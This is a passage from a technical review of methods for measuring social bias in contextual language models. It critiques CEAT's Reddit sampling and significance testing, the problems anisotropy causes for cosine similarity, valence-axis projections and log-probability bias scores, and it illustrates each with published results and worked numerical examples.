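Their other main finding is that significant effects on pleasantness were nearly always larger when they compared white men's names with Black women's names than when they compared names by race or gender alone. Lepori (2020), in *Unequal Representations*, tested whether BERT's vectors for women's names group with words such as "woman" and "female" better than men's names do. For white names they did, with a fit of 0.373 for women's names against 0.020 for men's. For Black names the order was reversed, at 0.116 for women's names and 0.323 for men's. GloVe got both right for Black names. If BERT's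 vector for a Black woman's name barely encodes that she is a woman, a test on such names is not clearly about Black women. However, Lepori fed BERT the names without a sentence, and a template may supply some of the missing gender information.

### Drawing contexts from Reddit

A template is still only one context, and a model's bias can depend on the context. Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, give an example in which BERT fills in a blank. It completes "Men excel in" with "science" and "Women excel in" with "sports", but for both "The man is known for his" and "The woman is known for her" it suggests "wit". Their Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) drops templates and samples from sentences that people have written:

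1. Take the word lists of a WEAT test and collect sentences that contain each word from 500 million Reddit comments made in 2014.
2. Run the sentences through the model and store the word's vector from each one. For BERT, GPT and GPT-2 this is the top layer's vector for the last piece of the word, which in a left-to-right model is the only piece that reflects the whole word.
3. Draw one stored vector at random for each word.
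4. Compute an ordinary WEAT effect size from the drawn vectors.
5. Repeat the draw 10,000 times. A word with at least 10,000 sentences never uses the same one twice, while rarer words reuse theirs.
6. Combine the 10,000 effect sizes into a weighted average.

Sampling is necessary because the combinations multiply quickly. Four lists of five words, with two sentences per word, already allow 1,048,576 of them.

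The average comes from random-effects meta-analysis, a method for pooling studies whose true effects may differ. If ESᵢ is the effect size from draw i, the combined effect size is

CES = sum of (vᵢ × ESᵢ) / sum of vᵢ, where vᵢ = 1 / (Vᵢ + σ²)

Vᵢ is the uncertainty within draw i, and σ² is the variance between draws. Less certain draws get a smaller weight, vᵢ. The standard error of the CES is the square root of 1 / (sum of vᵢ), and the p-value is computed from the CES divided by this standard error. Because the p-value is two-sided, CEAT can also detect associations that run against a stereotype.

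Guo and Caliskan ran each test twice, once with a separate sample of sentences for each model and once with the same sentences for all four models. The table lists the scores from the separate samples first and those from the shared sample second. All the scores have p-values below 0.01.

| Test | ELMo | BERT | GPT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers/insects, pleasantness | 1.40 / 1.35 | 0.97 / 0.64 | 1.04 / 1.01 | 0.14 / 0.21 |
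| Instruments/weapons, pleasantness | 1.56 / 1.59 | 0.94 / 0.54 | 1.12 / 1.09 | −0.27 / −0.21 |
| European/African American names, pleasantness | 0.49 / 0.47 | 0.44 / 0.31 | −0.11 / −0.10 | −0.19 / 0.09 |
| Male/female names, career/family | 1.27 / 1.31 | 0.92 / 0.41 | 0.19 / 0.11 | 0.36 / 0.34 |
| Science/arts, male/female terms | 0.33 / 0.51 | −0.07 / 0.17 | 0.26 / 0.35 | −0.16 / −0.05 |
| Mental/physical disease, temporary/permanent | 1.00 / 1.01 | 0.53 / 0.40 | 0.08 / −0.23 | 0.10 / −0.21 |
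| Black women's/white men's names, stereotypes of each | 1.24 / 1.25 | 0.77 / 0.98 | 0.07 / 0.23 | 0.02 / −0.19 |

They conclude that ELMo is the most biased model, followed by BERT, GPT and GPT-2. ELMo had ranked last for bias in Tan and Celis's study, which fits the suspicion of a coding error there. They also conclude that biases against Black and Mexican American women are the strongest. This comparison isn't quite fair, because the tests for these groups use stereotypes that people had listed for those groups, while the race tests use general words for pleasantness. The lists for Black women and white men also include "darkskinned" and "blond", and linking those words to the names is not in itself a prejudice.

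Thirteen of the 56 scores from fresh samples are negative, eight of them for GPT-2. Guo and Caliskan suggest that this happens because some words appear more often in contexts that go against the stereotype. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same sentences gave 1.59 for ELMo and −0.21 for GPT-2 on instruments and weapons. The negative score would mean that GPT-2 associates pleasantness more with weapons than with musical instruments. It seems more likely that the test does not work on GPT-2's top-layer vectors, in which case GPT-2's low scores on race and gender are not evidence of fairness.

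CEAT's ranking of the models may also partly reflect how much their vectors vary from sentence to sentence. Effect sizes varied most in GPT-2, then in GPT, BERT and ELMo, the reverse of the order for bias. Guo and Caliskan think that a model whose vectors depend more on context has less room for general stereotypes. But drawing one random sentence per word also adds noise to the association scores, which lowers d just as the template words do in SEAT. In the earlier example, the group means differ by 0.08 and the standard deviation is 0.045, so d is 1.8. If the choice of sentence adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.10, the total standard deviation rises to about 0.11 and d drops to roughly 0.7, although the average association has not changed.

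### What a significant CEAT score means

All 56 scores from fresh samples were significant at the 5% level, including some scores of just 0.01 or 0.02. If the effect sizes have a standard deviation of 0.5, the mean of 10,000 independent draws has a standard error of 0.5 / √10,000 = 0.005. A combined effect of 0.02 is then four standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.00006, although the effect is a tenth of the 0.2 that psychologists call small.

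The researcher chooses the number of draws. When Guo and Caliskan cut it to 1,000, every score changed by less than 0.1, but five results stopped being significant. GPT's score on one of the race tests went from 0.01, with p below 0.01, to 0.00, with p = 0.70. Guo and Caliskan say that small effects are expected to be insignificant and suggest adding draws in borderline cases. But with enough draws, any nonzero average becomes significant.

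The variance calculation in the paper's appendix has a separate flaw. It sets Vᵢ to the variance of the association scores, which measures how much the words' cosines differ. The meta-analysis formula requires the variance of the effect size, which is on a different scale. If the association scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, Vᵢ is 0.0025. For two sets of eight words and an effect size of 0.5, the usual formula for the variance of Cohen's d gives about 0.26, roughly a hundred times as much.

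This error hardly affects the p-values. When all the Vᵢ equal some V, and s², the observed variance of the effect sizes, is larger than V, the appendix's formula for σ² reduces to s² − V. Each weight is then 1 / (V + s² − V) = 1 / s², so V cancels, the combined effect is a plain average and its standard error is s / √10,000. The error does matter for interpreting the spread, because with V so small, nearly all the variation counts as real differences between contexts. Two sets of eight scores that were pure noise would also produce effect sizes with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so a wide distribution may mean only that one sentence per word is a noisy way to run a WEAT.

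The larger problem is that the 10,000 draws are not independent evidence about social groups. For common words, they are close to independent as samples of sentences, but they all use the same few names and attribute words. The p-value therefore only indicates whether the average for these particular words would stay on the same side of zero with more sentences from the same source. For a claim about women's names in general, the relevant sample is the eight names on the list, and adding Reddit comments doesn't enlarge it. Resampling names as well as sentences would give much larger and more accurate standard errors for that claim.

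In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) ran CEAT's career/family test on ten versions of RoBERTa with random weights, which had learned nothing from any text. The result was significant for three of them, with an average score of 0.12 in those three. At the 5% threshold they used, about one false alarm in twenty would be expected, but ten networks are too few to establish the actual rate. Trained RoBERTa scored 0.49, so the size of the score seems to carry some information that the p-value lacks. Orgad and colleagues used only this test because it was the only one that detected bias in trained RoBERTa. They also found that CEAT tracked bias in trained applications less closely than a measure of how easily gender can be read from the vectors.

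Husse and Spitz got scores close to the originals when they repeated CEAT, and the only nonsignificant ones were for gender in one model, BLOOM. The close match is reassuring about the code, but when almost every result is significant, significance can't separate biased models from unbiased ones.

### What the corpus adds

The choice of sentences can change a score by much more than its standard error. BERT's career/family score was 0.92 with one sample of Reddit sentences and 0.41 with the other. Its science/arts score went from −0.07 to 0.17, with a p-value below 10⁻³⁰ both times, so a researcher would report a significant association against the stereotype from the first sample and a significant stereotype from the second.

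Templates have the advantage of placing both groups in identical sentences, which CEAT loses by using sentences from Reddit. If users write more hostile comments around African American names, the vectors for those names will reflect that hostility, even if the model adds none. The score then combines the model's bias with that of the commenters. Guo and Caliskan acknowledge that the corpus reflects its contributors' biases and that they had no way to check whether it represents natural language. Putting both groups' names into the same Reddit sentences would separate the two sources of bias, though some of the sentences would be unnatural.

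Ordinary text also brings back the problem of multiple meanings. Guo and Caliskan describe their words as unambiguous because experts chose them, but their list of white men's names includes "Frank" and "Jack", which are also ordinary words. *Sense Embeddings are also Biased* (2022) discusses "black", which can mean a colour or a race. A contextual model can represent the two senses differently, but a procedure that selects sentences by a word's spelling mixes them again, so a comment about a black car counts as evidence about race.

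Later researchers have applied CEAT to other corpora to judge the text rather than the embedding model. In *Automated Bias Assessment in AI-Generated Educational Content Using CEAT Framework*, Peng, Shen and colleagues (2025) used it on AI-written lessons for tutors. They had GPT-4o pick the target and attribute words from each lesson and compared the resulting scores with scores from human word lists. The correlation was 0.993, but it was based on only four lessons. This agreement between word lists does not establish whether a score of 0.23 for one lesson and −0.17 for another corresponds to anything a reader would recognise as bias.

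### One number for a distribution

Guo and Caliskan present the distribution of effect sizes as CEAT's main advantage, and the survey *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (2024) calls CEAT more robust for the same reason, but both mostly report combined scores. A combined score near zero can come from a model with hardly any association in any draw, or from one with strong associations in both directions. For example, if the draws follow a normal curve with a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.5, only 52% are positive and 95% fall between about −0.96 and 1.00, a range that describes the model better than a p-value of 0.00006 does.

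Reporting the whole distribution would help, but it would not show in which situations a model is biased. Each effect size comes from a set of unrelated sentences, one for every word on the four lists. A draw with d = 1.5 might combine a comment about football, a recipe and a complaint about a landlord. To test whether bias is worse in comments about work, for example, a researcher would have to group the sentences by topic before sampling them, which CEAT does not do.

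### Averaging the contexts into one vector

The last approach reduces the contextual model to a static table with one vector per word. Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020), in *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, collected sentences containing a word, computed its vector in each, and combined the vectors by taking the minimum, maximum or mean of each entry. They also tried feeding the model the word alone. The mean worked best, both for combining the vectors of a word's pieces and for combining its vectors across contexts. They object to SEAT's bleached templates, which carry little meaning, because sentence encoders learn from meaningful sentences. They suggest that an average over ordinary sentences can represent a model's bias across contexts.

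To check that the new vectors still carried meaning, they compared cosine similarities with human ratings of 4,917 word pairs. On one set of ratings, SimLex-999, the rank correlation was 0.50 for the smaller BERT (from 100,000 sentences), 0.44 for word2vec and 0.37 for GloVe. On the smallest set, RG65, BERT's correlation rose from 0.52 with 10,000 sentences (about five per word) to 0.70 with 100,000 (about fifty per word). With more sentences, the best results also tended to come from later layers, whose vectors vary more with context.

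Averaging a word's vectors across sentences helps a bias test by removing much of the noise that drawing single sentences adds. In the earlier example, averaging fifty sentences per word would cut the noise from 0.10 to about 0.014, if noise falls with the square root of the number of sentences, and d would recover from 0.7 to about 1.7. Averaging also leaves one vector per word, so a permutation test would again count each name once. The p-values would be larger than CEAT's because they would reflect the length of the word lists.

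Reducing a word's contextual vectors to a single static vector loses whatever depends on context. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) found that a static vector could explain, on average, less than 5% of the variation in a word's vectors in every layer of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. Static vectors made from the lower layers nevertheless beat GloVe on many benchmarks, so the small shared part seems to hold much of a word's general meaning. *Obtaining Better Static Word Embeddings Using Contextual Embedding Models* (2021) uses a contextual model to train better static vectors, partly to study how much of a word's meaning is independent of context. The shared part may not, however, hold the biases that affect a model's behaviour. If a model treats women differently only in sentences about engineering, an average over all sentences will mostly miss it. Bommasani and colleagues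 leave open whether the static vectors are reliable stand-ins for the model.

They compared several bias measures, though not WEAT, across models, layers and word lists, 3,542 combinations in all. Results differed widely between layers of the same model and between the two sizes of BERT, which were trained on the same text. The measures also ranked the models differently. One takes the difference between a profession's cosine with the average male vector and its cosine with the average female vector. On this measure the smaller GPT-2 scored 0.018 and RoBERTa 0.008, far below word2vec's 0.075. Another averages the profession's cosines with all the gendered words, and it reversed the order, with GPT-2 at 0.65, RoBERTa at 0.85 and word2vec at 0.24. This second measure doesn't subtract similarity to one gender from similarity to the other, so it also gives a high score to any model whose vectors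 all point in similar directions, even if the model favours neither gender.

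## Whether cosine similarity measures association in contextual models

WEAT compares word vectors by cosine similarity, whichever vector a researcher picks for each word. This is well supported for word2vec and GloVe, because their cosines agree well with people's ratings of how similar two words are. May and colleagues suspected that cosine similarity fails for sentence encoders, and later work on the geometry of contextual models gives more specific reasons for doubt.

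### Anisotropy

If a model's vectors pointed evenly in all directions, two random words would have a cosine of 0 on average. In an anisotropic model, the vectors point in similar directions, which raises this average. Kawin Ethayarajh's *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* was the first paper to measure anisotropy in contextual models. It sampled 1,000 word vectors from different sentences and averaged the cosines between them. The average was above 0 in every layer of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 except ELMo's input layer, which ignores context. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and then rose to almost 1 in the twelfth and last layer.

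A raw cosine is hard to interpret without a baseline. Where random pairs average 0.99, a cosine of 0.95 means that two vectors are less alike than a typical random pair. Ethayarajh adjusted for this by subtracting each layer's random-pair average from the cosines measured in that layer.

### A few dimensions dominate

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, asked which of a vector's entries, or dimensions, cause the anisotropy. A cosine is a sum with one term per dimension:

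cos(u, v) = sum over all dimensions i of (uᵢ × vᵢ) / (|u| × |v|)

Researchers averaged each dimension's contribution to cosine similarity over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia, for four contextual models whose vectors have 768 dimensions. In the most anisotropic layers, one to three dimensions supplied nearly all of the average cosine, whereas each dimension would supply a small share if anisotropy were a property of the whole space. In the last layer of XLNet, one dimension has an average value of 180, while the others average about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

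A dimension whose value is about the same for every word can raise the average cosine without affecting which pairs are more similar. To check for this, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top dimensions, recomputed the cosines and correlated them with the original ones. The squared correlation, r², is the share of the variation in the original cosines that the remaining dimensions explain.

| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the top dimension | r² without the top dimension | r² without the top three |
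|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.124 | 0.150 |
| word2vec | about 0.1 | under 11% | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| GloVe | about 0.1 | under 11% | 0.987 | 0.954 |

In layer 11 of BERT, the other 767 dimensions explain less than 5% of the variation in cosine similarity. Removing a dimension from the static embeddings hardly changes their cosine similarities. But a dimension can contribute a large share of the average cosine similarity without determining most of the variation. In layer 11 of GPT-2, the top dimension contributes 28% of the average, yet the other dimensions still explain 96.7% of the variation (r² = 0.967).

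Timkey and van Schijndel then tested whether the models rely on these dimensions. In each of the last four layers, they set one dimension at a time to zero and measured how much the model's word predictions changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the dimensions that dominate cosine similarity had almost no influence on the predictions. The mismatch was milder in BERT. Across the models, a dominant dimension often affected predictions more than an ordinary one did, but never in proportion to its weight in the cosine. The cosine between two of GPT-2's final-layer vectors therefore mostly reflects dimensions that hardly affect its predictions.

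The dominant dimensions respond strongly to full stops and to a token's position. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, tokens at the start of a text have an average pairwise cosine above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere. This matters for SEAT's templates because "___ is here" puts the name at the start and "This is ___" does not. But a test that compares names in the same position of the same template avoids much of the variation that Timkey and van Schijndel found in running text, so their r² values probably overstate how much the dominant dimensions distort such a test.

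### What this does to a WEAT score

Suppose that anisotropy changes every cosine in the same way, from cos to c + k × cos, where c is a constant and k a positive factor. A word's association score becomes

s′(w) = [c + k × mean cos(w, a)] − [c + k × mean cos(w, b)] = k × s(w)

The constant cancels, and the factor k changes neither d nor the p-value, as when the scores were divided by 100 in the first worked example. Uniform anisotropy therefore does not distort WEAT results, and subtracting a baseline, as Ethayarajh did, would not change a WEAT score.

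A dimension with the same large value m in every word vector has exactly this effect if the rest of each vector has the same length r. If cos is the cosine without that dimension, the cosine with it is (m² + r² × cos) / (m² + r²). With m = 10 and r = 1, every cosine lies between 0.98 and 1, but d is the same as without the dimension.

The trouble starts when a dominant dimension varies between words. Take a target word w and two attribute words a and b:

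w = (1, 0, 10), a = (1, 0, 3), b = (0, 1, 10)

In the first two coordinates, w matches a exactly and shares nothing with b. But the third coordinate dominates the cosine, and w and b have the same value there. The cosine of w with a is 31 / (√101 × √10) = 0.975, and with b it is 100 / 101 = 0.990. The association score is −0.015, so w counts as closer to b.

This would invalidate a test that scores words one at a time, such as the comparison of occupations with employment figures. WEAT itself is less vulnerable because it compares two sets of target words. For example, a second target word y = (0, 1, 10), which matches b in the first two coordinates, scores −0.056. That is lower than the score of w, so the test still ranks the two words correctly. But if the third coordinate of y is −10, y scores +0.036 and the ranking reverses.

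The general rule follows from splitting the score by dimension. If every vector is scaled to length 1, the difference between the two target sets' mean scores is

sum over all dimensions i of (Xᵢ − Yᵢ) × (Aᵢ − Bᵢ)

where Xᵢ is the average value of dimension i in the target set X, and likewise for the other sets. A dominant dimension can bias the result only if both the target sets and the attribute sets differ on it. If the attribute sets differ on it but the target words vary at random, it goes into the standard deviation and pushes d towards zero. This could explain GPT-2's low and erratic CEAT scores, which came from its top layer.

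Word frequency distorts the cosines of contextual models too. In one regression in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022), the cosine between two uses of a word in the same sense fell by about 0.01 each time the word's frequency doubled. At that rate, the cosine would be about 0.1 lower for a word a thousand times as common as another. The names of a majority and a minority group can therefore differ in how tightly their vectors cluster, even if the model associates both with the same things.

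### Standardising the dimensions

The simplest fix is to standardise the vectors by subtracting each dimension's mean over a large sample of text and dividing by its standard deviation, so that no dimension dominates because of its scale. Timkey and van Schijndel tried this on 4,577 word pairs that people had rated for similarity, using vectors averaged over several hundred sentences per word. Standardising brought the cosines closer to the human ratings in every layer of every model except the early layers of BERT. After standardisation, the last layers matched the ratings about as well as the middle ones, although earlier studies had concluded that the last layers lose much of a word's meaning.

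Subtracting the mean alone was not enough for the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant dimensions also have very high variance. Replacing each vector's values with their ranks helped everywhere, but often less than standardising.

Timkey and van Schijndel found that standardised cosines match people's judgments of word similarity better than raw cosines do, which makes them a more sensible basis for WEAT. They did not run a bias test on the standardised vectors, so their results don't establish that the resulting bias scores are more accurate.

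### Removing principal components

Principal components are the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *VAST*, subtracted the mean from GPT-2's vectors and removed the top components, and they did check what happened to bias scores. VAST, the Valence-Assessing Semantics Test, measures how well a model's vectors reflect valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant a word is. For each word in a list that people have rated, it computes

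[mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)] / standard deviation of cos(w, x) over all attribute words x

with WEAT's pleasant and unpleasant words as attributes. The VAST score is the correlation between these values and the human ratings.

In GPT-2's top layer, eight of the 768 dimensions made up more than 80% of a vector's length. The VAST score for that layer was only 0.32 on a list of 399 words, each placed in the template "This is ___". Removing eight components raised the score to 0.76. In XLNet, removing five raised it from 0.56 to 0.76, and nearly all of the gain came from the first one. Raw cosines in GPT-2's top layer are thus a poor measure of even an association as plain as the one between words like "murder" and unpleasantness.

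The vectors evidently still contained the information, but the improvement depends on how it is measured. Timkey and van Schijndel tried the same method on the same layer of GPT-2 and found no significant improvement in agreement with similarity ratings, however many components they removed. Valence may be easier to recover than finer differences in meaning. The studies also disagree somewhat about what the dominant directions do. Wolfe and Caliskan found that the top eight components of a word's vector predicted the next word's part of speech slightly better than the rest of the vector did. However, zeroing GPT-2's dominant dimensions barely changed its predictions. Both results can be true if the model also stores the same grammatical information elsewhere.

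After the repair, eight of the ten original WEAT tests gave results more in line with the stereotype. Wolfe and Caliskan conclude that the dominant directions had masked GPT-2's biases, noting that other researchers had found bias in its text. That is plausible, but a higher score is more valid only if the model has the bias, and they did not check each test's score against GPT-2's behaviour. They also report that some effect sizes, especially for names, vary with the number of components removed. A researcher can choose that number by maximising the VAST score, without looking at the bias results, but a good VAST score on words like "murder" does not guarantee that the same number is right for names.

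GPT-2 also splits rare names into pieces. On a larger word list, the VAST score reached at most 0.46 for words in several pieces, compared with 0.70 for words in one piece. Word frequency may explain some of this gap, since the comparison did not control for it.

### Projecting onto a valence axis

Another approach replaces cosine similarity with a learned direction for pleasantness, or valence. Omrani Sabbaghi, Wolfe and Caliskan (2023), in *Evaluating Biased Attitude Associations of Language Models in an Intersectional Context*, trained a linear classifier to separate the vectors of WEAT's 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words. The classifier maximizes the gap between the two groups, and the valence axis is the direction perpendicular to the boundary between them. A word's score is the projection of its vector onto this axis, which equals their inner product up to a constant factor.

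The three-coordinate example shows why the classifier can work better than cosine similarity. Suppose nine of ten pleasant words are (1, 0, 3) and the tenth is (1, 0, 10), while nine of ten unpleasant words are (0, 1, 10) and the tenth is (0, 1, 3). Cosine similarity still puts w = (1, 0, 10) on the unpleasant side, with a score of −0.008. The widest gap between the groups depends only on the first two coordinates, so the classifier gives the third no weight and puts w on the pleasant side. The two exceptional words make this possible by showing that the third coordinate is irrelevant. Fifty words are too few to show this for every one of several hundred dimensions.

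To measure bias, Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues built 4,096 phrases such as "a young thin … female person", each with one word from each of twelve pairs. They then projected the top-layer vector of "person" in each phrase. The effect size for a pair compares the projections for phrases containing one word with those for phrases containing the other. The first two rows of the table give correlations with human valence ratings for single words in each model's top layer. The other rows give effect sizes, and a positive value means that the first word of the pair makes "person" more pleasant.

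| | ALBERT | GPT-Neo | RoBERTa | T5 | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation using cosine | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| Correlation using projection | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Smart/stupid | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.48 |
| Educated/ignorant | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.81 | −0.22 | −0.04 |
| Cisgender/transgender | 1.34 | 0.24 | 1.22 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Heterosexual/homosexual | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
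| White/black | 0.35 | −0.12 | 0.14 | 0.31 | −0.08 |
| Christian/Muslim | 0.27 | −0.15 | −0.63 | 0.01 | −0.16 |
| Male/female | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.93 | 0.01 |

Projection correlates better than cosine with the valence ratings in all five models, but this improvement does not carry over to the phrases. "Smart/stupid" and "educated/ignorant" can serve as controls, since "stupid" and "ignorant" are plainly unpleasant words. T5 has the highest correlation but fails both controls, while RoBERTa has the lowest and passes both easily. So an axis that ranks single words correctly may not measure how a description changes the vector of "person", and the bias scores depend on that change. The phrases may be part of the problem, because many are contradictory (a person can be described as both "educated" and "illiterate") and the twelve descriptions always appear in the same order.

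Results for the social group comparisons also differ between models. Only sexual orientation and gender identity gave a significant effect in the expected direction in all five models. Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues leave the link between these scores and the models' output to future work.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations*, extended the valence axis to four newer instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using the same classifier and twelve pairs. When they used the vector of a word's last piece, projections correlated with human valence ratings at 0.84 to 0.87 for two Llama models and Mistral, and at 0.75 for Qwen2.5. With the first piece, the correlations fell to between 0.37 and 0.71. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.71 for valence across 44,728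 words, but only 0.23 for arousal (how exciting or calming a word is). An axis for another quality, such as career against family, would therefore need its own validation.

It would also need validation in each model. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) derives an axis from short emotional stories instead of word lists. In all six sizes of Qwen3 and in Mistral-7B, this axis correlated above 0.85 with a human reference for valence. The correlation was lower in Llama-4-Scout and two Gemma models, and too weak to detect in three older small models, including BLOOM. All three of these 2026 checks compare projections with human judgments of valence. They show that recent models encode pleasantness in a form that a projection can recover, but they do not show whether a projection measures prejudice against a group.

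### When the scale of the dimensions is arbitrary

All the repairs change how much weight each dimension gets, but there may be no correct weighting. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) studied recommender systems that predict a user's interest in an item from the inner product of two vectors. Doubling one dimension in all the item vectors and halving it in all the user vectors leaves every inner product, and therefore every prediction, unchanged, but it changes the cosines between items. Steck and colleagues derive an extreme case in which a scaling that preserves the predictions gives any two different items a cosine of 0.

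This freedom depends on how the model is trained. One common penalty on large values leaves the scaling open, while another fixes it, though not necessarily at a scaling suited to comparing meanings. Steck and colleagues prove this only for linear models, but they expect similar or worse problems in deep networks because different layers may end up with different scalings.

*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) makes a similar argument for the hidden layers of neural networks. A linear transformation of one layer's vectors has no effect on the output if the next layer's weights undo it. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, such a transformation changed the cosine similarities between hidden vectors by 0.13 on average but left every prediction unchanged.

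Two models with identical behaviour could therefore get opposite WEAT scores. If the third coordinate in the earlier example is divided by ten and the next layer multiplies it by ten, the model's predictions stay the same. But the cosine of w with a is now 0.88 and with b only 0.50, so w is now closer to a than to b, the reverse of before. Standardising and whitening are both ways to choose a scaling, and whitening also removes the correlations between dimensions, but neither choice follows from the model's behaviour. A linear classifier can in principle compensate for any rescaling, but the widest-gap rule uses distances, so even the valence axis may change with the scale.

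These arguments concern what could happen, but a trained model has one particular scaling, which can be useful in practice even if it is arbitrary in theory. GloVe's cosines, for example, agree with human ratings although its training also works with inner products. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) adds that the problem disappears if training keeps all vectors at length 1, as it does for many recent sentence encoders. Scaling the vectors to length 1 afterwards does not help, because the arbitrary scaling has already affected their directions. WEAT's formula divides by the lengths only after training, so the test is better justified for an encoder trained on cosine similarity than for BERT or GPT-2.

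Even where cosine similarity measures association, its scale differs between encoders. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) compares cosines with human similarity ratings and finds that raw cosines rank pairs in roughly the right order. But a cosine of 0.8 corresponds to 0.763 on the human scale for one encoder and 0.189 for another. The effect size d removes this difference only if the relationship between the two encoders' scales is linear. Otherwise, two encoders that rank all the word pairs identically can get different values of d.

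## Measuring association by the words a model predicts

Two models can make identical predictions and still get opposite WEAT scores if their vectors are scaled differently. Measuring bias from the predictions avoids this problem. BERT and related models are masked language models, which learn to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides. For each blank, the model assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary. A researcher can give it "___ is a programmer" and compare the probabilities of "he" and "she". This method uses the task the model learned in training, and it doesn't require computing cosines or choosing among layers and vectors.

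### The log probability bias score

Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, turned this idea into a version of WEAT. Comparing "he" and "she" directly would not be enough, because a model may expect "he" more often in any sentence. They correct for this by also hiding the occupation:

1. Write a template with a slot for the target word and a slot for the attribute word, such as "[target] is a [attribute]".
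2. Fill in the attribute, hide the target, and record the probability of the target word. For "he", this is its probability in "___ is a programmer".
3. Hide the attribute as well, and record the target word's probability in "___ is a ___". This is the prior probability.
4. Compute the association as ln(probability with the attribute / prior probability).

The log probability bias score is the association for one target word minus the association for the other. Suppose showing "programmer" raises the probability of "he" from 0.30 to 0.60 and lowers that of "she" from 0.15 to 0.10. The associations are ln 2 = 0.69 and ln(2/3) = −0.41, so the score is about 1.10. Without the correction, it would be ln(0.60/0.10) = 1.79, but 0.69 of that arises because "he" was already twice as likely as "she" before any occupation was shown.

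The correction also hides any preference between the pronouns that doesn't depend on the occupation. If the probabilities stayed at 0.30 for "he" and 0.15 for "she" when "programmer" was included, the score would be 0, although "he" would still be twice as likely as "she". Because the score uses ratios, a rise in probability from 0.0003 to 0.0006 counts as much as a rise from 0.30 to 0.60.

Kurita and colleagues compute an effect size by averaging the scores for each attribute word, subtracting the mean of one attribute list from the mean of the other, and dividing by the standard deviation over all attribute words. Their permutation test shuffles the attribute words, whereas WEAT's shuffles the target words. Husse and Spitz consider this method the most substantial change among the adaptations of WEAT they review, because it measures association by probability.

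### Five WEAT tests on BERT

They ran five of the 2017 tests with both methods. An asterisk marks p below 0.01.

| Test | WEAT on GloVe | WEAT on BERT | Log probability score on BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers/insects, pleasantness | 1.54* | 0.67 | 0.87* |
| European/African American, pleasantness | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.89* |
| Male/female, career/family | 1.81* | 0.50 | 1.13* |
| Male/female, mathematics/arts | 1.06 | 0.68 | 0.85* |
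| Male/female, science/arts | 1.25* | 0.88 | 0.96* |

In BERT, all five associations tested were significant with the new score and none were with WEAT. For race, the new score was significant even though it was lower than WEAT's. The small number of words explains at least part of this. Kurita and colleagues dropped target words that were missing from BERT's vocabulary, which left only five African American names, and they shortened the other list to match. With ten names, WEAT's permutation test has only 252 equal splits to compare. Even GloVe's racial association was no longer significant with the same short lists.

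For the new score, Kurita and colleagues replaced the original target words, including those names, with a few common words, because many of the originals made the templates ungrammatical, which lowered their probabilities. "Black" and "white" stand for the racial groups, and "he", "she", "boys", "girls", "men" and "women" stand for the genders. The significance test shuffles the pleasant and unpleasant words, of which there are many more than ten. The comparison therefore changes the formula, the target words and the permutation test, so it can't show that cosine similarity caused WEAT to fail. SEAT results for BERT had already changed a great deal when gendered terms replaced names.

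### Whether finding more bias makes a better measure

Kurita and colleagues conclude that WEAT is not an effective measure for BERT, or that researchers need a better way of building the vectors. WEAT missed even the flowers and insects control, which is a good argument for this conclusion. But the study, like the one from 2017, did not test any association that should be absent, so a test that reported bias everywhere would also have found all five.

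Another of their results suggests that this matters. They scored lists of job titles, skills and character traits for "he" against "she". The share of words leaning towards "he" was 88.5% for job titles, 84.0% for skills, 80.0% for positive traits and 78.9% for negative traits. A stereotype doesn't easily explain why both positive and negative traits lean towards "he". More likely, the template raises "he" relative to "she" for almost any word, so a score of 0 is not the neutral point.

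Rewording the template supports this explanation. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* repeats the trait test on RoBERTa and changes only the phrasing:

| Template | Positive traits leaning male | Negative traits leaning male |
|---|---|---|
| "[target] is [attribute]" | 21.74% | 21.10% |
| "[target] was [attribute]" | 66.52% | 70.96% |
| "[target] can be described as [attribute]" | 6.09% | 2.74% |

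Changing the tense makes a model that seemed to favour women seem to favour men. But the results for positive and negative traits move together, and the gap between them never exceeds five percentage points, so the wording seems to shift all the scores at once, whatever the trait means. Counting the scores above 0 does not correct for this shift. The effect sizes in the BERT comparison are less vulnerable to it, because subtracting one attribute list's scores from the other's cancels any shift that the two lists share.

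### A case study on pronouns

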